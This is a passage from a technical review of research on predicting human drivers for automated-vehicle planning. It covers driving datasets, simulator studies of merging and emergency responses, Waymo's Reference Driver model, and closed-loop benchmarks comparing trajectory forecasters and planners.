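In a more demanding test, Khanzada and colleagues scored each outcome on distance from other road users, progress and comfort, and had the network choose the action with the best predicted score. It chose the best of the thirteen actions in 39% of scenes, compared with 13% for always following the expert. However, the smallest distance to other road users was on average 3 cm shorter than with the expert's choices. The researchers therefore added a safety margin large enough to cover nearly all the network's errors in predicting that distance.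 With this 7.5 m margin, the network rejected every alternative to the expert's action, because its predictions were good enough to rank the actions but not to show that any of them was safe.

BranchDrive separates the effect of the car's action from everything else in the scene, which is what supporters of response-based planning need. But software drives every vehicle in it, so a planner trained on those reactions learns how the software responds rather than how human drivers do. Rahmani and colleagues note that simulators such as CARLA typically move the surrounding traffic by simple rules or by replaying recordings.

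Repeating the exercise with people would be difficult, because someone who sees the same scene thirteen times will remember it. Researchers could instead give each group of people a different version and compare the groups, much as Srinivasan and colleagues varied how urgent their emergencies were. With thirteen actions and 30 people for each, one scene would need 390 participants.

### The missing combination

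The table compares the main datasets. The rates are those of the signals listed, where the published description gives them.

| Dataset | What it records | Size | Dangerous events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open Motion | Positions of vehicles around the recording car, 10 a second | Over 570 hours | No count; 28,666 interactions |
| INTERACTION | Positions of all vehicles at 11 places, 10 a second | 16.5 hours, 40,054 vehicles | Some near-collisions, one slight collision |
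| InterHub | Positions from four other datasets | 65,399 interactions | No count |
| Honda | One car's throttle, brake pressure and steering, 100 a second | 104 hours | No count |
| IAMCV | One car's accelerator, brake (on or off) and steering | 15 hours | No count |
| Volkswagen fleet | One car's speed and acceleration, and the gap ahead, 10 a second after processing | Over 16,000 recordings, more than 170 drivers | No count |
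| COMMOTIONS | One person's driving among programmed cars | 80 people | 160 staged near-crashes |
| DISC | One person's position, speed and eye movements among programmed cars | 107 people, 1,207 drives | Twelve staged scenarios |
| CARLA emergencies | One person's path among programmed cars, 20 a second | 11 people, 22.5 hours | 1,879 staged emergencies, 717 with a collision |
| BranchDrive | Throttle, brake and steering of one software-driven car, 20 a second | 606 scenes, 13 actions each | Scenes chosen for a safety-relevant manoeuvre |

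None of these datasets contains the pedal and steering inputs of several real drivers interacting with each other near an automated car in a near-crash. The four views differ most about this situation. Researchers therefore have to infer how drivers influence each other from vehicle positions, study pedal use one driver at a time, and study emergencies using people who are reacting to a program.

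Adding more instrumented cars to ordinary traffic would fill the gap only slowly. If one car in a thousand recorded its driver's inputs, and cars met at random, both drivers' inputs would be recorded in one out of a million two-car conflicts. An automated car would also have to be nearby. Crash data don't fill the gap either. Wang and colleagues point out that existing accident datasets usually consist of video from one car or raw crash-recorder readings, without precise paths for the vehicles involved.

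Coupled driving simulators come closest, because they can record the inputs of two people reacting to each other. The merging experiment by Siebinga and colleagues recorded pedal inputs this way, but participants couldn't steer and no automated car took part. Researchers could add a steering wheel, a third driver and an automated car with existing equipment. Participants would still know that a crash couldn't hurt them, so researchers would need to check their reactions against the few real near-crashes with good recordings.

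## What people do with pedals and wheel in a conflict, and whether an automated car changes it

Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023), in *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator*, describe the merging encounters that their Communication-Enabled Interaction model reproduces.

Eighteen people with an average age of 25 drove in nine fixed pairs. They watched the road from above on a computer screen and controlled only their speed, using the pedals of a game controller, while the software kept each car in its lane. Both cars started in a tunnel, where participants could see them but not control them. Once both cars had left the tunnel, participants had control for about five seconds, over the 50 m before the lanes joined.

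The two participants were instructed to keep the starting speed and avoid a collision. Neither had the right of way, and they could not see or hear each other. The steering wheel vibrated when a driver strayed from the starting speed. If they collided, the pair lost 20 seconds, which was longer than a whole trial.

In each of the eleven starting conditions, the cars would collide if both drivers held their speed. The conditions differed in how far ahead one car would be at the merge point (up to 4 m) and in how much faster it was (0 or 0.8 m/s). Each pair of drivers drove every condition ten times. Of the 990 trials, 28 (2.8%) ended in a collision.

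When neither driver had an advantage, each side went first about half the time. In five of the ten uneven conditions, the same side went first in every trial without a collision, and in a sixth condition only one trial went the other way. In the other four, one side went first in a large majority of trials. Siebinga and colleagues summarise the pattern with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = -0.32 + 1.15\,h - 3.41\,\Delta v$$

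P is the probability that the left driver goes first, h is her projected lead at the merge point in metres, and Δv is how much faster she is in m/s. These are the probabilities it gives for four of the conditions:

| Left driver's projected lead | Her extra speed | Her position when control begins | Chance that she goes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | None | 4 m ahead | 99% |
| 4 m | 0.8 m/s | Level | 82% |
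| None | None | Level | 42% |
| None | 0.8 m/s | 4 m behind | 5% |

The minus sign before Δv means that, for a given projected lead, the faster car was less likely to go first. If two cars will reach the merge point together, the faster one must be behind when the drivers gain control, and the driver behind usually gave way. Drivers didn't go by present position alone, however. If they had, 0.8 m/s of extra speed would have cancelled a projected lead of 4 m, but in the regression it cancels only about 2.4 m.

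In the simulator, differences between pairs of drivers affected who went first only when neither driver had a clear advantage in position or speed. This helps prediction, because a planner can measure positions and speeds from outside. It also makes explanations based on character less convincing. Siebinga and colleagues point to an earlier study of recorded traffic that called drivers "rude" if they overtook a merging car and "courteous" if they slowed for it. Some of the "rude" drivers may just have been ahead.

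The drivers also settled most conflicts early. At equal speeds, the cars were typically off a collision course about 1.6 seconds after the drivers gained control if the cars started level, and after about 0.6 seconds if the driver who went first had a 4 m lead. In most trials without a collision, one driver accelerated and the other slowed as soon as they could. They had apparently worked out who would go first while still watching in the tunnel.

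### Constant acceleration between decisions

Plots of the drivers' speeds are mostly straight lines with sharp corners. A straight line means constant acceleration, so the drivers seem to have chosen a pedal position and held it until something prompted a new decision.

Many game-theoretic driver models instead assume that a driver recalculates the best input at every moment. If the model also penalises the squared difference between her actual and preferred speeds, as many do, she should ease off gradually as she nears her preferred speed, and the plot should curve. Siebinga and colleagues conclude that drivers do not optimise continuously, even approximately or with random errors. They think drivers look for a plan that is good enough and keep to it until it no longer is.

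This conclusion comes from looking at the plots, without a statistical test. The equipment may also have encouraged steady inputs, because the car needed no steering and the wheel vibrated whenever the driver deviated from the starting speed. But an earlier study of truck drivers found the same pattern, so it is probably not just a product of this simulator.

For a planner, an error in the shape of a driver's acceleration matters less than an error in the timing of her decisions. Suppose a driver brakes steadily at 1 m/s² for two seconds, and the model predicts braking that fades from 1.5 to 0.5 m/s². The predicted position is wrong by only 0.33 m at the end. If the driver instead switches from braking at 1 m/s² to accelerating at 1 m/s², and the model predicts the switch half a second too late, the error two seconds after the switch is 1.75 m. Continuous optimisation may therefore be a usable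 approximation between decisions, but a planner also needs a model of what triggers the next decision.

The CARLA tests showed that in an emergency, a driver's current acceleration is a poor guide to the next second or so. This is probably because drivers then make new decisions much more often. Current acceleration would be a good guide if they held the pedals and wheel steady.

The view from above probably made the outcomes more regular than on a road, because two cars' speeds are easier to judge from there than from a driver's seat. Participants could not steer, so they could not swerve or edge towards a lane line, which is one way drivers show what they want. Each participant also knowingly met the same partner 110 times and could learn that person's habits, whereas the other driver at a real merge is usually a stranger.

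### How quickly drivers respond in an emergency

Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) argue in *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* that drivers' response times depend on how the situation develops, so no fixed set of numbers can be right. Safety calculations often treat reaction time as a fixed property of drivers, and an influential review from 2000 gave about 0.7 seconds for expected events, 1.25 for unexpected ones and 1.5 for surprise intrusions. Engström, Liu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which the car ahead braked. Average response times ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the time gap between the cars when braking began explained 88% of the variation between studies.

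Part of the explanation is what the driver can see. As a car gets closer, its image grows, and researchers call the rate of growth looming. For a car of width *w* at distance *d*, it is approximately

$$\dot\theta \approx \frac{w\,\Delta v}{d^2}$$

where Δv is the closing speed. Suppose two cars travel at 15 m/s and the one ahead, which is 1.8 m wide, brakes at 6 m/s². Engström and colleagues treat a looming of 0.05 radians per second as the point where the driver behind can be certain that she is closing in. With a gap of 15 m, looming reaches that level after about 0.8 seconds. With a gap of 30 m, it takes about 1.8 seconds, so a driver who leaves a longer gap also gets clear evidence later.

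Response time also depends on what the driver expects. A driver approaching a red light expects the car ahead to brake and may already be slowing, so its brake lights are no surprise. Engström and colleagues therefore measure response time from the first evidence that contradicts the driver's expectation, and predict it from how long that evidence takes to become clear.

They fitted this model to 36 events from SHRP2, a study in which more than 3,000 Americans drove instrumented cars for up to a year. SHRP2 doesn't reliably include pedal or steering signals, so annotators had to judge from the car's acceleration when each driver responded. The annotated response times therefore include the foot's movement to the brake and any delay in the brakes.

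*A farewell to brake reaction times?* (2016), a larger analysis of real emergencies, also found that drivers' braking depended strongly on the urgency of the situation, as measured by looming. It covered 116 rear-end crashes and 241 near-crashes involving cars, trucks and buses. A planner that assumes everyone reacts after one second would overestimate the reaction times of drivers who are very close and underestimate those of drivers further back.

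### Braking or steering

Speed partly determines whether a driver can avoid a collision by braking or by swerving. A car travelling at v m/s and braking at 8 m/s² needs v²/16 metres to stop before a stationary obstacle. To move 2 m sideways while accelerating sideways at 5 m/s², it needs about 0.9v metres. At 10 m/s, braking takes 6.3 m and swerving takes 8.9 m. At 25 m/s, braking takes 39 m and swerving takes 22 m.

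Drivers' choices follow this only loosely. *Looking for an out* (Johnson, Engström and colleagues, 2025) reviews simulator studies in which a car pulls out from the side. Drivers tended to brake when they had more time and swerve when they had less. In a study of real rear-end conflicts, however, drivers preferred braking when time was short. A rule learned from one kind of conflict may therefore fail in another.

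Johnson and colleagues ran their own experiment with 64 drivers at the University of Leeds, recording the accelerator, brake and steering wheel. After about 13 uneventful minutes at 40 mph, an oncoming car began to drift into the participant's lane, about five seconds before the two would collide. Each person faced this only once, so nobody could learn to expect it. The drift came in three versions:

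| Where the oncoming car was heading | Drivers | Crashed | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across the participant's lane to the roadside | 21 | 2 | Steered towards the centre of the road, often after braking |
| Into the middle of the participant's lane | 22 | 19 | No common pattern |
| Only partly into the participant's lane | 21 | 1 | Steered slightly towards the roadside, mostly without braking |

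The drivers had equally little time in all three versions, but in the middle one they couldn't tell whether the other car would keep crossing or return to its own lane. Many steered towards the roadside and then changed their minds. The three who avoided a collision all steered towards the centre without braking, and two of them then ran partly off the road. If the oncoming car had turned back, steering towards the centre would probably have caused a crash.

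The researchers explain the difference using reachable sets. They calculated where the oncoming car could go if it steered back at up to 4 m/s² but did not move further across, and removed those positions from the ones the participant could reach. A safe path opened before the cars met in the two easier versions, but not in the middle one.

This supports using reachable sets for planning, since they also help explain when drivers find a way to avoid a collision. It also suggests that if an automated car swerves out of its lane in an emergency and its path is ambiguous, an oncoming driver may be unable to avoid it even with several seconds to react.

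Drivers took about 3.5 to 4 seconds to brake or steer, much longer than the roughly one second found in studies where a car pulls out suddenly. The drift developed slowly, and waiting gave drivers more information. *Benchmarking Driver Responses in Head-On Conflicts* (2026) likewise divides responses to head-on emergencies into stimulus, wait and response. A planner should therefore not treat an oncoming driver as unaware just because she hasn't reacted.

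The Leeds simulator was a fixed seat in front of a monitor, and no one could get hurt, so the differences between the three versions are more trustworthy than the exact crash rates or response times.

### Waymo's reference driver

Waymo (2026) uses a model called Reference Driver (ReD) to assess how well its robotaxis avoid crashes. Its earlier model, NIEON, predicts when an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict would respond. ReD also predicts how that driver would brake, steer and revise her plan. *Nature Communications* published the research behind ReD in 2026.

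The model in *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) is based on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which people act to avoid surprise. Surprise here means roughly how far the future the driver expects falls short of what she wants, such as keeping her speed, staying in her lane and not crashing.

At each step, the simulated driver estimates the other car's position and speed from the size and growth of its image. It can't detect very slow growth, so it detects braking later when the other car is further away. It then generates many possible paths for the other car, using a bicycle model with random variations. The variations favour paths that obey traffic rules until the other driver starts to break one.

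If the driver's plan now looks bad, surprise builds up. When it reaches a threshold, she compares a limited number of new plans and picks the best one. Switching between the pedals takes 0.2 seconds.

In one simulated run, the driver was following another car at 15 m/s with a gap of 1.5 seconds when the car ahead braked hard. She took 0.6 seconds to perceive the braking, another 0.6 to decide on a new plan, and 0.2 to move her foot, or 1.4 seconds in total. If she then braked as hard as the car ahead, the gap would shrink from 22.5 m to 1.5 m. A planner therefore needs to consider the driver behind, as well as whatever is in front, before it brakes hard.

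Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model's settings by hand to match the data from the Leeds experiment and published results on rear-end conflicts, which came from experiments and from recordings of real driving in the United States and Africa. When an oncoming car headed into the middle of the lane, the model crashed in about 82% of simulations, while 86% of the Leeds drivers crashed.

They then tested the same settings on a Canadian simulator study that they hadn't used for tuning. A car turned right on red in front of the participant, either from a standstill or without stopping. Each version had 26 participants, counting only the first emergency each person faced. The model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of the participants'. Like them, the model avoided most crashes when the other car started from a standstill and often crashed when the other car hadn't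 stopped. This is good evidence that the model can handle a new kind of conflict, although the test covered only two versions of that conflict.

Removing parts of the model shows why people crash in these situations. The simulated driver avoided every crash with the car that didn't stop when the model lacked the gradual build-up of surprise, and nearly every crash when it lacked the expectation that others follow the rules. The version without that expectation was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic, however, much like a planner that allows for every possible input. Letting the full model compare ten times as many plans reduced its crash rate in the middle Leeds version from 82% to 52%.

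Waymo calls ReD a benchmark for a "careful and competent" driver, which is close to the wording of the new UN rules. But the participants whose behaviour shaped the model were ordinary licence holders, and it reproduces their failures. A driver who crashes 82% of the time in a given scenario may still be a high enough standard if the crash was hard to avoid, and the Leeds results suggest that few people could have avoided it.

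ReD can't represent two drivers working out who goes first, because it assumes that the other car doesn't react to the driver. *Resolving space-sharing conflicts in road user interactions through uncertainty reduction* extends the approach to two interacting road users. ReD also uses one set of values for everybody, so its response times vary less than people's do.

The work on ReD also gives some evidence against relying on position forecasts in emergencies. Schumann and colleagues tested ADAPT, a learned trajectory forecaster, on the drifting-car scenario, and it did not match human behaviour well. They suspect the mismatch came from its training objective and a lack of dangerous moments in its training data. MTR's results in the CARLA study suggest that a forecaster retrained on emergencies might do better.

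### Three styles of automated car

In the merging and emergency studies above, the other car was either human-driven or followed a fixed path. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 50 New York drivers responded to three styles of automated car. The participants drove in virtual-reality headsets, using pedals and a steering wheel. The automated car adjusted its speed to reach a four-way junction with yield signs when they did.

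One style always yielded and another never did. The third, called contingent, used a neural network trained on encounters between human drivers to decide when to go. Adding up the researchers' trial counts shows how often the participant went first:

| Style of automated car | Trials | Participant went first |
|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 5% |
| Contingent | 200 | 58% |
| Always yields | 199 | 76% |

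The car's own behaviour explains most of this, since a car that never yields will usually get through first. But participants let the car that always yields go first in about a quarter of trials, so an automated car that tries to give way can't be sure the other driver will go.

The researchers wanted to predict the participants' accelerations as well. Their response map is a formula for the participant's acceleration, scaled from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration):

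$$u(t) = b + \sum_{\tau}\bigl(w_\tau \cdot x_h(t-\tau) + m_\tau \cdot x_{av}(t-\tau)\bigr)$$

Here x_h and x_av are the positions of the participant's car and the automated car. The delay τ runs from 0.5 to 3.5 seconds, which allows half a second for reaction and uses three seconds of past motion. Linear regression finds the weights w and m and the constant b.

They fitted a separate map for each combination of seven scenarios, three styles and two outcomes (who went first). Of these 42 groups, 31 had enough data. They tested each map by leaving out one trial at a time and predicting it from the others. The mean squared error was below 1 in all 31 groups, which they judge a good fit because the largest possible error is 4.

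That standard is too easy to meet. The acceleration is always between −1 and 1, so a formula that always predicted zero would also have a mean squared error of at most 1. The two worst maps had errors of 0.63 and 0.59, so they were typically wrong by almost 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1. Always predicting zero would probably have done better, unless the drivers spent most of the time near full braking or full acceleration. Both maps also come from a scenario listed as excluded.

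The maps may be useful where their errors are small, but only a comparison with a simple baseline could show whether they are. At 20 frames a second, each map has roughly 240 weights, and some groups had fewer than ten trials to fit them. In 19 of the 31 groups, the maps showed the expected pattern of drivers braking as the automated car approached and accelerating once it had passed.

The differences between styles are also hard to interpret. In one scenario, participants who let the car go first braked near the yielding and contingent cars but accelerated behind the one that never yielded, because it cleared the junction quickly. But nearly everyone let the unyielding car go first, while only a minority, perhaps unusually hesitant, did so for a yielding car, so some of the difference may come from comparing different kinds of people. The researchers describe the responses as significantly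 different but report no statistical test.

### Do people drive differently around automated cars?

In *Modeling the Effects of Autonomous Vehicles on Human Driver Car-Following Behaviors*, Wen, Jian and He used recordings from Waymo's cars on public roads to test whether people follow an automated car differently from a human-driven one. They fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to each case of a human driver following either kind of car. The fitted values, which represent habits such as the preferred headway, differed significantly between the two groups.

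In a model trained to infer drivers' preferences, those preferences also differed when the driver was following an automated car. The model predicted the followers' paths more accurately than the Intelligent Driver Model and several learned alternatives. This evidence comes from real traffic, where drivers risked real crashes and were not taking part in an experiment.

However, a driver with the same habits might get different fitted values simply because the car ahead drove differently. In the Intelligent Driver Model, the comfortable braking rate affects the follower's acceleration only when the gap is closing or opening. Behind a car that drives very smoothly, it has little effect, so almost any value could fit the data.

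Simulator studies, such as the merging experiment by Scarì and colleagues, can control the situation better. *Dataset for driving behaviors study in the mixed traffic environment* (2026), from Beihang University, contains drives by 50 people who met automated and human-driven cars at a crossing without signals, up to three times each. It provides raw data but no results.

The studies also differ in what people knew about the other car:

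| Study | Setting | What it compares | Did drivers know the car was automated? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Public roads | Following an automated or a human-driven car | Nobody asked them | Fitted habits and preferences differ |
| Scarì and colleagues | Simulator, 20 people | Merging with an automated car or a person | No, but 13 noticed a difference between cars | Felt safe less often; some became bolder, others more cautious |
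| Broaddus and colleagues | Simulator, 50 people | Three styles of automated car | Not stated | Went first in 5% to 76% of trials |
| Beihang dataset | Simulator, 50 people | Meeting an automated or a human-driven car | Not stated | Data only |

Test tracks combine real cars with controlled conditions, as in the Ontario experiment. That experiment did not test whether its six participants would have followed a human driver differently. Wen and colleagues say that field experiments leave out much of real traffic, such as large changes of speed and the influence of other vehicles.

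### Can models of human traffic be carried over?

A driver may respond differently to an automated car because of how it moves or because of what she thinks it is. If she responds only to its movements, a model trained on human traffic could still work, provided its training data include cars that move in a similar way. But if she pulls out in front of a robotaxi because she thinks robotaxis always stop, she will respond differently to a human-driven car that moves the same way, and the model can't account for the difference.

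None of the four studies in the table separates these causes. An experiment could separate them by having the same car make the same movements while telling half of the participants that it is automated and the other half that a person is driving. Scarì and colleagues came closest, because their participants believed they were meeting only each other. The differences in what participants reported must therefore have started with the car's movements, at least until participants became suspicious.

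Some parts of a driver model should carry over well to encounters with automated cars. The time it takes to move a foot between pedals and the difficulty of judging a distant car's speed don't depend on who is driving the other car. The habit of holding a steady pedal position probably carries over too. Expectations about who will yield are much less likely to carry over. In ReD, the simulated driver expects the other car to stop at a red light, so she responds late when it doesn't. A driver who distrusts robotaxis might respond earlier.

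Training on recordings from automated cars solves only part of the problem. For example, people were driving the Waymo cars that recorded Baniodeh and colleagues' training data, so other drivers probably saw a car that looked automated but moved like a human-driven one. Such data could capture reactions to a robotaxi's appearance, but not to how its software drives. Recordings of driverless operation contain both, but they become outdated when a software update changes how the car merges or when other drivers get used to the car.

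A model trained on human-only traffic is therefore a reasonable starting point for routine driving, but a planner shouldn't rely on the model's estimates of who will yield without checking them against encounters with the automated car. In common situations, if 90% of drivers yield to a human-driven car but only 80% yield to the automated one, about 85 comparable encounters would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. A fleet would need far longer to collect enough near-crashes, and the Leeds experiment shows how much the result can depend on small differences in the other car's path.

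## Does better prediction make driving safer?

Researchers test predictions in two ways. In an open-loop test, they compare the predictions with recorded traffic, and nothing acts on the predictions. In a closed-loop test, a planner uses the predictions to drive, and the researchers score the driving. A model that predicts recorded traffic well can still cause a planner to make poor decisions.

This is partly because other drivers react to the car's own movement, and a recording contains their reactions only to what the recorded car did, as in the slip-road example.

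Forecasts can also change abruptly from one moment to the next. Suppose a forecaster gives the car ahead a 51% chance of turning off and a 49% chance of going straight, then reverses these figures a tenth of a second later. Its best-of-six score doesn't change, but a planner that uses only the most probable path will start to speed up and then brake, possibly several times. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) points out that standard benchmarks score a single prediction against the recording, so they can't detect errors that build up while a car keeps acting on new forecasts.

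Average error also hides rare cases. Suppose one forecaster is wrong by 0.5 m for 99 drivers and by 10 m for the one who suddenly brakes, while another is wrong by 0.65 m for all 100. The first has the lower average error, about 0.6 m, but a car that planned with the second would be much safer.

### Eight forecasters and two planners

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) connected different forecasters to two planners and had each combination drive in nuPlan, a simulator based on more than 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. They used three neural networks (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot) and a smaller version of each with 50% to 86% fewer learned parameters. A simple forecaster extended each vehicle's present motion along either one path or six variants. An "oracle" gave the planner every vehicle's recorded future motion.

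The single-path planner uses only the most likely path for each vehicle and relies on replanning to correct mistakes. The branching planner prepares for several possible paths, as *CogDrive* does.

The researchers chose 50 scenes of 15 seconds each, including merges, lane changes and pedestrian crossings. In each scene, the automated car and another road user were heading for the same point and at some moment were due to reach it less than about three seconds apart. nuPlan scores each scene from 0 to 1 for qualities such as progress, comfort and time to collision. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road. The prediction errors in the table come from ordinary recordings and count only the best of six guesses.

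| Forecaster | Average error | Single-path planner: score | Collisions in 50 scenes | Branching planner: score | Collisions in 50 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 0 m | 0.746 | 6 | 0.881 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.697 | 6 | 0.818 | 4 |
| MTR, small | 0.64 m | 0.697 | 8 | 0.850 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.654 | 7 | 0.837 | 3 |
| Wayformer, small | 0.53 m | 0.693 | 5 | 0.836 | 2 |
| AutoBot | 0.60 m | 0.585 | 7 | 0.790 | 4 |
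| AutoBot, small | 1.20 m | 0.580 | 7 | 0.805 | 2 |
| Present motion | 3.89 m (one path), 2.23 m (six) | 0.697 | 9 | 0.748 | 2 |

Changing the planner affected collisions much more than changing the forecaster did. Across all eight forecasters, the single-path planner had 55 collisions in 400 runs and the branching planner had 19. The branching planner also drove about 11% slower, which may explain some of the improvement. The single-path planner collided in six scenes even with perfect foresight, so those collisions must come from the planner or from simulated traffic that couldn't brake for it.

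Better forecasts raised the branching planner's score from 0.748 with the simple forecaster to at least 0.79 with every network and 0.881 with perfect foresight. But the simple forecaster led to only two collisions, and five of the six networks led to at least as many. The simple forecaster's score was lower because the car drove more slowly and less smoothly, and on average came closer to a collision. In this test, better forecasts mostly improved driving quality, and there were too few collisions to tell how much they improved safety.

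Small differences between the networks' scores could easily be chance. The reduced MTR scored 0.032 more than the full version, but over 50 scenes that is equivalent to fewer than two scenes changing from 0 to 1. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest another explanation, that large networks may be too closely fitted to the benchmarks. Either way, the result gives a developer little reason to use a network seven times larger to reduce the average error by 4 cm.

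The networks were also less accurate in the 50 interactive scenes, where accuracy mattered most. Wayformer's average error rose from 0.57 m across all of nuPlan's recordings to 0.87 m in these scenes, and the other full-size networks' errors also rose by about half.

Flicker probably explains some of the single-path planner's results. The researchers measured flicker as how far the predicted position for the same future moment moved from one forecast to the next, relative to the vehicle's speed. The two AutoBot versions flickered about twice as much as the other networks and had the lowest scores with this planner. The simple forecaster flickered least and matched the best network's score. However, AutoBot also gave the least reliable probabilities, so flicker may not be the only cause of its low scores.

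The other vehicles in these scenes followed their recorded movements and couldn't react to the automated car. This made the comparison fair by keeping the traffic identical for every forecaster, but the study can't show whether predicting drivers' reactions to the car helps.

### When the traffic can react

*What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (Tran, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested eight forecasters, from a constant-speed model to large neural networks, with two planners in a simulator where other road users respond to the automated car. One planner avoids collisions over a short period and ignores uncertainty. The other searches through many possible futures, including other road users' reactions. The study ran each forecaster in 50 scenarios and calculated a driving score by averaging safety, speed and smoothness. Collisions were rare with the second planner,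 so the study measured safety by how often another road user was within a metre of the car.

A forecaster's average error on recordings from the same simulator did not indicate how well the car drove when using it. With the second planner, the car even tended to drive better with forecasters that had larger errors. The researchers then measured the error while the car was driving, when other road users could react to the car. Smaller errors in this test went with better driving for both planners.

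Tran and colleagues attribute 77% of the original mismatch for the first planner, and 70% for the second, to the difference between recorded and reactive traffic. By the same measure, scoring several guesses instead of one explains 70% of the mismatch for the first planner, so these percentages aren't shares of a whole. They also rest on only eight forecasters. The researchers measured the error and the driving score in the same runs, so either could affect the other. A car that drives erratically may make the people around it harder to predict.

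Computing time mattered too. The second planner consults the forecaster repeatedly as it searches, so a slow forecaster leaves it less time to compare plans. The researchers slowed the simulation to see what would happen if the planner had more time:

| Forecaster | Time per forecast | Driving score in real time | With 10 times as long | With 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 1 ms | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
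| LSTM, a simple network | 10 ms | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT, a larger network | 24 ms | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours (copies similar past cases) | 224 ms | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

When the planner had to run in real time, predicting that other cars would keep a constant speed clearly worked best. When it had 30 times as long to compute, the simple network did slightly better. Faster computers would reduce the network's disadvantage in real time, as would a planner that needs only one forecast per step.

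Unlike Bouzidi and colleagues, Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between flicker and driving. Different planners may explain this. Tran's first planner plans only a short way ahead, so changes at the far end of a forecast hardly affect it. The second allows for uncertainty. By contrast, the single-path planner in the nuPlan study optimises a longer plan around one predicted future.

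### What driving benchmarks have shown since 2023

The 2023 nuPlan challenge was an early sign that a planner can match recorded human driving poorly and still drive well. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), by Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, describes the planner that came first among 25 teams. It builds on the Intelligent Driver Model and adds a learned component. *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains that this component corrects only the distant part of the plan, which limits its influence on how the car drives. Without it, the planner scored 42 out of 100 for matching the recorded drivers. The Intelligent Driver Model alone also drove better than the best learned planner in the comparison.

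Rule-based planners have stayed competitive on this benchmark. *MDG* (2025) lists a score of 92.8 out of 100 for the 2023 team's rule-based planner in replayed traffic, and 89.9 for a newer learned planner. When the traffic could react, the rule-based planner scored 92.1 and the learned one 82.8. However, the reactive test may favour the rule-based planner, because both the planner and nuPlan's reactive traffic use the Intelligent Driver Model.

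In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced simulated traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model with vehicles controlled by a network trained on real driving. The Intelligent Driver Model responds only to the vehicle ahead, so it can react late when the automated car approaches from the side. With the same planner, 2.33% of the Intelligent Driver Model's vehicles collided with the automated car, compared with 1.45% of the network's. Peng and colleagues report that learned planners' strengths are clearer in the new traffic, so some of the rule-based planners' lead may come from the simulator.

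The choice of score also matters. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for learned planners. For seven planners, the distance between the planned path and the recorded driver's path was only weakly related to the closed-loop score. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.36, where −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with a better closed-loop score, though their own table gives about −0.14. For eight planners, a score based on collisions, leaving the road, time to collision, comfort and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with the closed-loop score.

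Progress alone had a correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.45 for collision avoidance. All eight planners scored at least 97.8 out of 100 for avoiding collisions, so that measure barely distinguished them. The closed-loop benchmark also penalises slow driving. The planner with the best collision-avoidance score came fifth of the eight on that benchmark, probably because it drove too cautiously. A higher driving score therefore doesn't always mean a safer car.

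These benchmark results concern how closely a planner's own path matches a human driver's, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of other vehicles. They also seem to conflict with Waymo's finding that simulated cars drove better as forecasting error fell. Baniodeh and colleagues explain that earlier studies compared networks with different designs and training goals, whereas the Waymo study changed only the scale of one design. Both findings can therefore be true, and a developer who improves one network with more data and computing power can expect better driving, but can't assume that the more accurate of two different networks will drive better.

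Waymo counted a simulated drive as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The published figure combines all three kinds of failure, so it doesn't show how far collisions fell.

A more recent paper, *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026), cites planners that do well on recordings but still collide in interactive scenes. Its method is designed to correct three common failures: stalling, driving towards a predicted conflict and braking abruptly.

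### Ignoring, inferring or knowing drivers' traits

Supporters of predicting intentions would object that all these forecasts predict positions. *Improving Automated Driving through Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) directly tested what a planner gains from knowing about drivers. In simulation, an automated car had to cross a four-lane freeway from the right lane to the left lane within a kilometre.

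The simulated drivers followed the Intelligent Driver Model, with preferred headways between one and two seconds, and a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. Under this rule, a driver changes lane if

$$(\tilde a_s - a_s) + p\,\bigl[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\bigr] > \Delta a$$

and the move wouldn't force the new follower to brake too hard. Here a is an acceleration now and ã is what it would be after the change, for the driver herself (s), her new follower (n) and her old follower (o). Her politeness is p, and Δa is the smallest gain that makes her move. Suppose a lane change would let her accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s², make her new follower brake by 0.8 m/s² and let her old follower gain 0.1 m/s². An aggressive driver, with p and Δa both zero, counts only her own gain and moves. For a timid driver, with a politeness of 1, the total is −0.2 m/s², so she stays.

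The researchers used the same search method in every version of the planner and changed only how it handled these traits. One version treated every driver as average. Another treated differences between drivers as random variation that it couldn't learn about. Three versions inferred drivers' traits from how they drove, and the last was given their exact values. Each result came from 5,000 simulations, and a simulation counted as unsafe if any vehicle braked harder than 4 m/s² or slowed below 15 m/s.

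The planner that assumed every driver was average usually reached its lane but caused many unsafe situations. The planner that treated differences between drivers as random was safe but reached its lane at most 80% of the time. The most complete inference method tracked the uncertainty in its estimates and planned for what it might learn later. Compared with the first two planners, it typically halved unsafe situations or raised the success rate by half. A simpler method, which inferred each driver's traits and then treated the average estimate as certain, often remained overconfident.

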